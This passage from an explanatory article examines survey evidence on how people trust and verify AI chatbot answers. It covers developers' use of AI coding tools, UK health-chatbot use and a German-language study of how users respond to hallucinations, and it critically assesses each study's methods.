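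If checking takes time *c* and doing the task takes time *t*, the assistant saves time whenever its chance of success is greater than *c*/*t*, here one in six. This assumes that her test catches every error, but real errors are often harder to find. In 2025, 66% of developers complained of solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time.

Developers seem to choose their tasks accordingly. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems, where a mistake would affect customers.

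The public often has no such test, and convenience may matter more. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* reports a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026. One in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a family doctor or another National Health Service provider, mainly out of convenience and curiosity. A significant minority said the chatbot had steered them away from professional care. Low stakes cannot explain this use, although some of the questions may have been about minor complaints.

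People have little choice about some of their AI use, because search engines display AI summaries without being asked. Six in ten US adults told Pew that they read these summaries, a larger share than use chatbots. Average trust among users can also fall without anyone becoming more suspicious, if enthusiasts adopt a product first and more doubtful people follow.

Distrust is also only part of the reason some people don't use chatbots. Among Americans who don't use them, six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, more than cited worries about privacy or accuracy.

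### How people decide what to check

Polls seldom record the reasoning behind an answer. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 German-speaking people, nearly all of them in Germany or Switzerland, mostly open questions about ChatGPT. Five had never used it. Of the other 187, 38% said they always checked its answers, 51% said they checked some, and 11% said they checked none.

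A quarter said they decided according to what might happen if the answer was wrong. One participant trusted an answer completely if a mistake would not matter, but only "70-80%" if it had to be correct. Another was more likely to check an answer if:

- an error would have a greater impact
- they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge
- the answer seemed illogical

The first two conditions are sensible, but the third is much less reliable, and some participants relied on it alone, checking only answers that seemed wrong or strange. A wrong return period may not sound strange, and the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment were poor at spotting wrong answers. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as one aid to judging answers, especially when checking is impossible, but warn that it can mislead. Intuition is probably little better than a guess for a customer who doesn't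 know a company's rules.

People can also misjudge the stakes. One participant would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions but relied on it heavily for purchases. Jake Moffatt's question about bereavement fares might have seemed like a routine purchase question, but the wrong answer cost several hundred dollars.

Some participants claimed to verify everything but accepted ChatGPT's summaries without question. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey, in which only 27% of German users regularly checked it. These figures are compatible with the 51% who check selectively, because people who check only some answers rely on the rest unchecked.

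The researchers recruited participants through their university, LinkedIn and email. They believe the number and variety of responses make the results representative of people from similar cultural backgrounds. That claim is too strong, because even a large group of volunteers can be unusually careful or unusually interested in AI. The study is better evidence of which rules people use than of how many people use each one.

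### Errors, security incidents and later trust

Ryser and colleagues come closest to linking people's own experience of errors to their later trust. About 68% of the users had noticed a hallucination, and another 14% were unsure whether they had. When asked how such experiences had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight decrease and 31% a significant loss.

The researchers conclude that people recalibrated their trust instead of losing it, but nearly a third reported a significant loss. The study did not measure how reliable ChatGPT was for each person's tasks, so it cannot show whether anyone's trust became more accurate. Those who reported no change may have expected mistakes from the start.

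The survey also included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants lost trust when they read it. "Damn, now I have even less trust," wrote one, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts. The 31% therefore includes some people who were reacting to the questionnaire rather than to an error they had encountered themselves.

None of these surveys asked whether news of a security incident had changed people's trust. Pew's question about personal information was about what people expect from AI in general, and Pew asked it two months before the Instagram takeovers began. In October 2026, after the takeovers, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Comparing that figure with Pew's would not show how the takeovers affected trust, because the surveys covered different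 countries and asked different questions.

A single survey also can't separate cause from effect. According to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 49% of developers who use AI daily trust it, compared with 30% of weekly users. Experience may have taught daily users that the tools work, or people who already trusted the tools may have chosen to use them more often. Or some developers may do work that AI handles well, which would lead them to both use and trust it more.

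Researchers could learn more by questioning the same people repeatedly. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could repeat a question about trust after a major breach and compare how answers changed among people who had and had not heard of it. To find out whether lower trust changes behaviour, researchers would also need records of use, and Ryser and colleagues suggest comparing survey answers with chat logs. People would have to agree to share their logs, and those who had lost the most trust would probably be the least willing.
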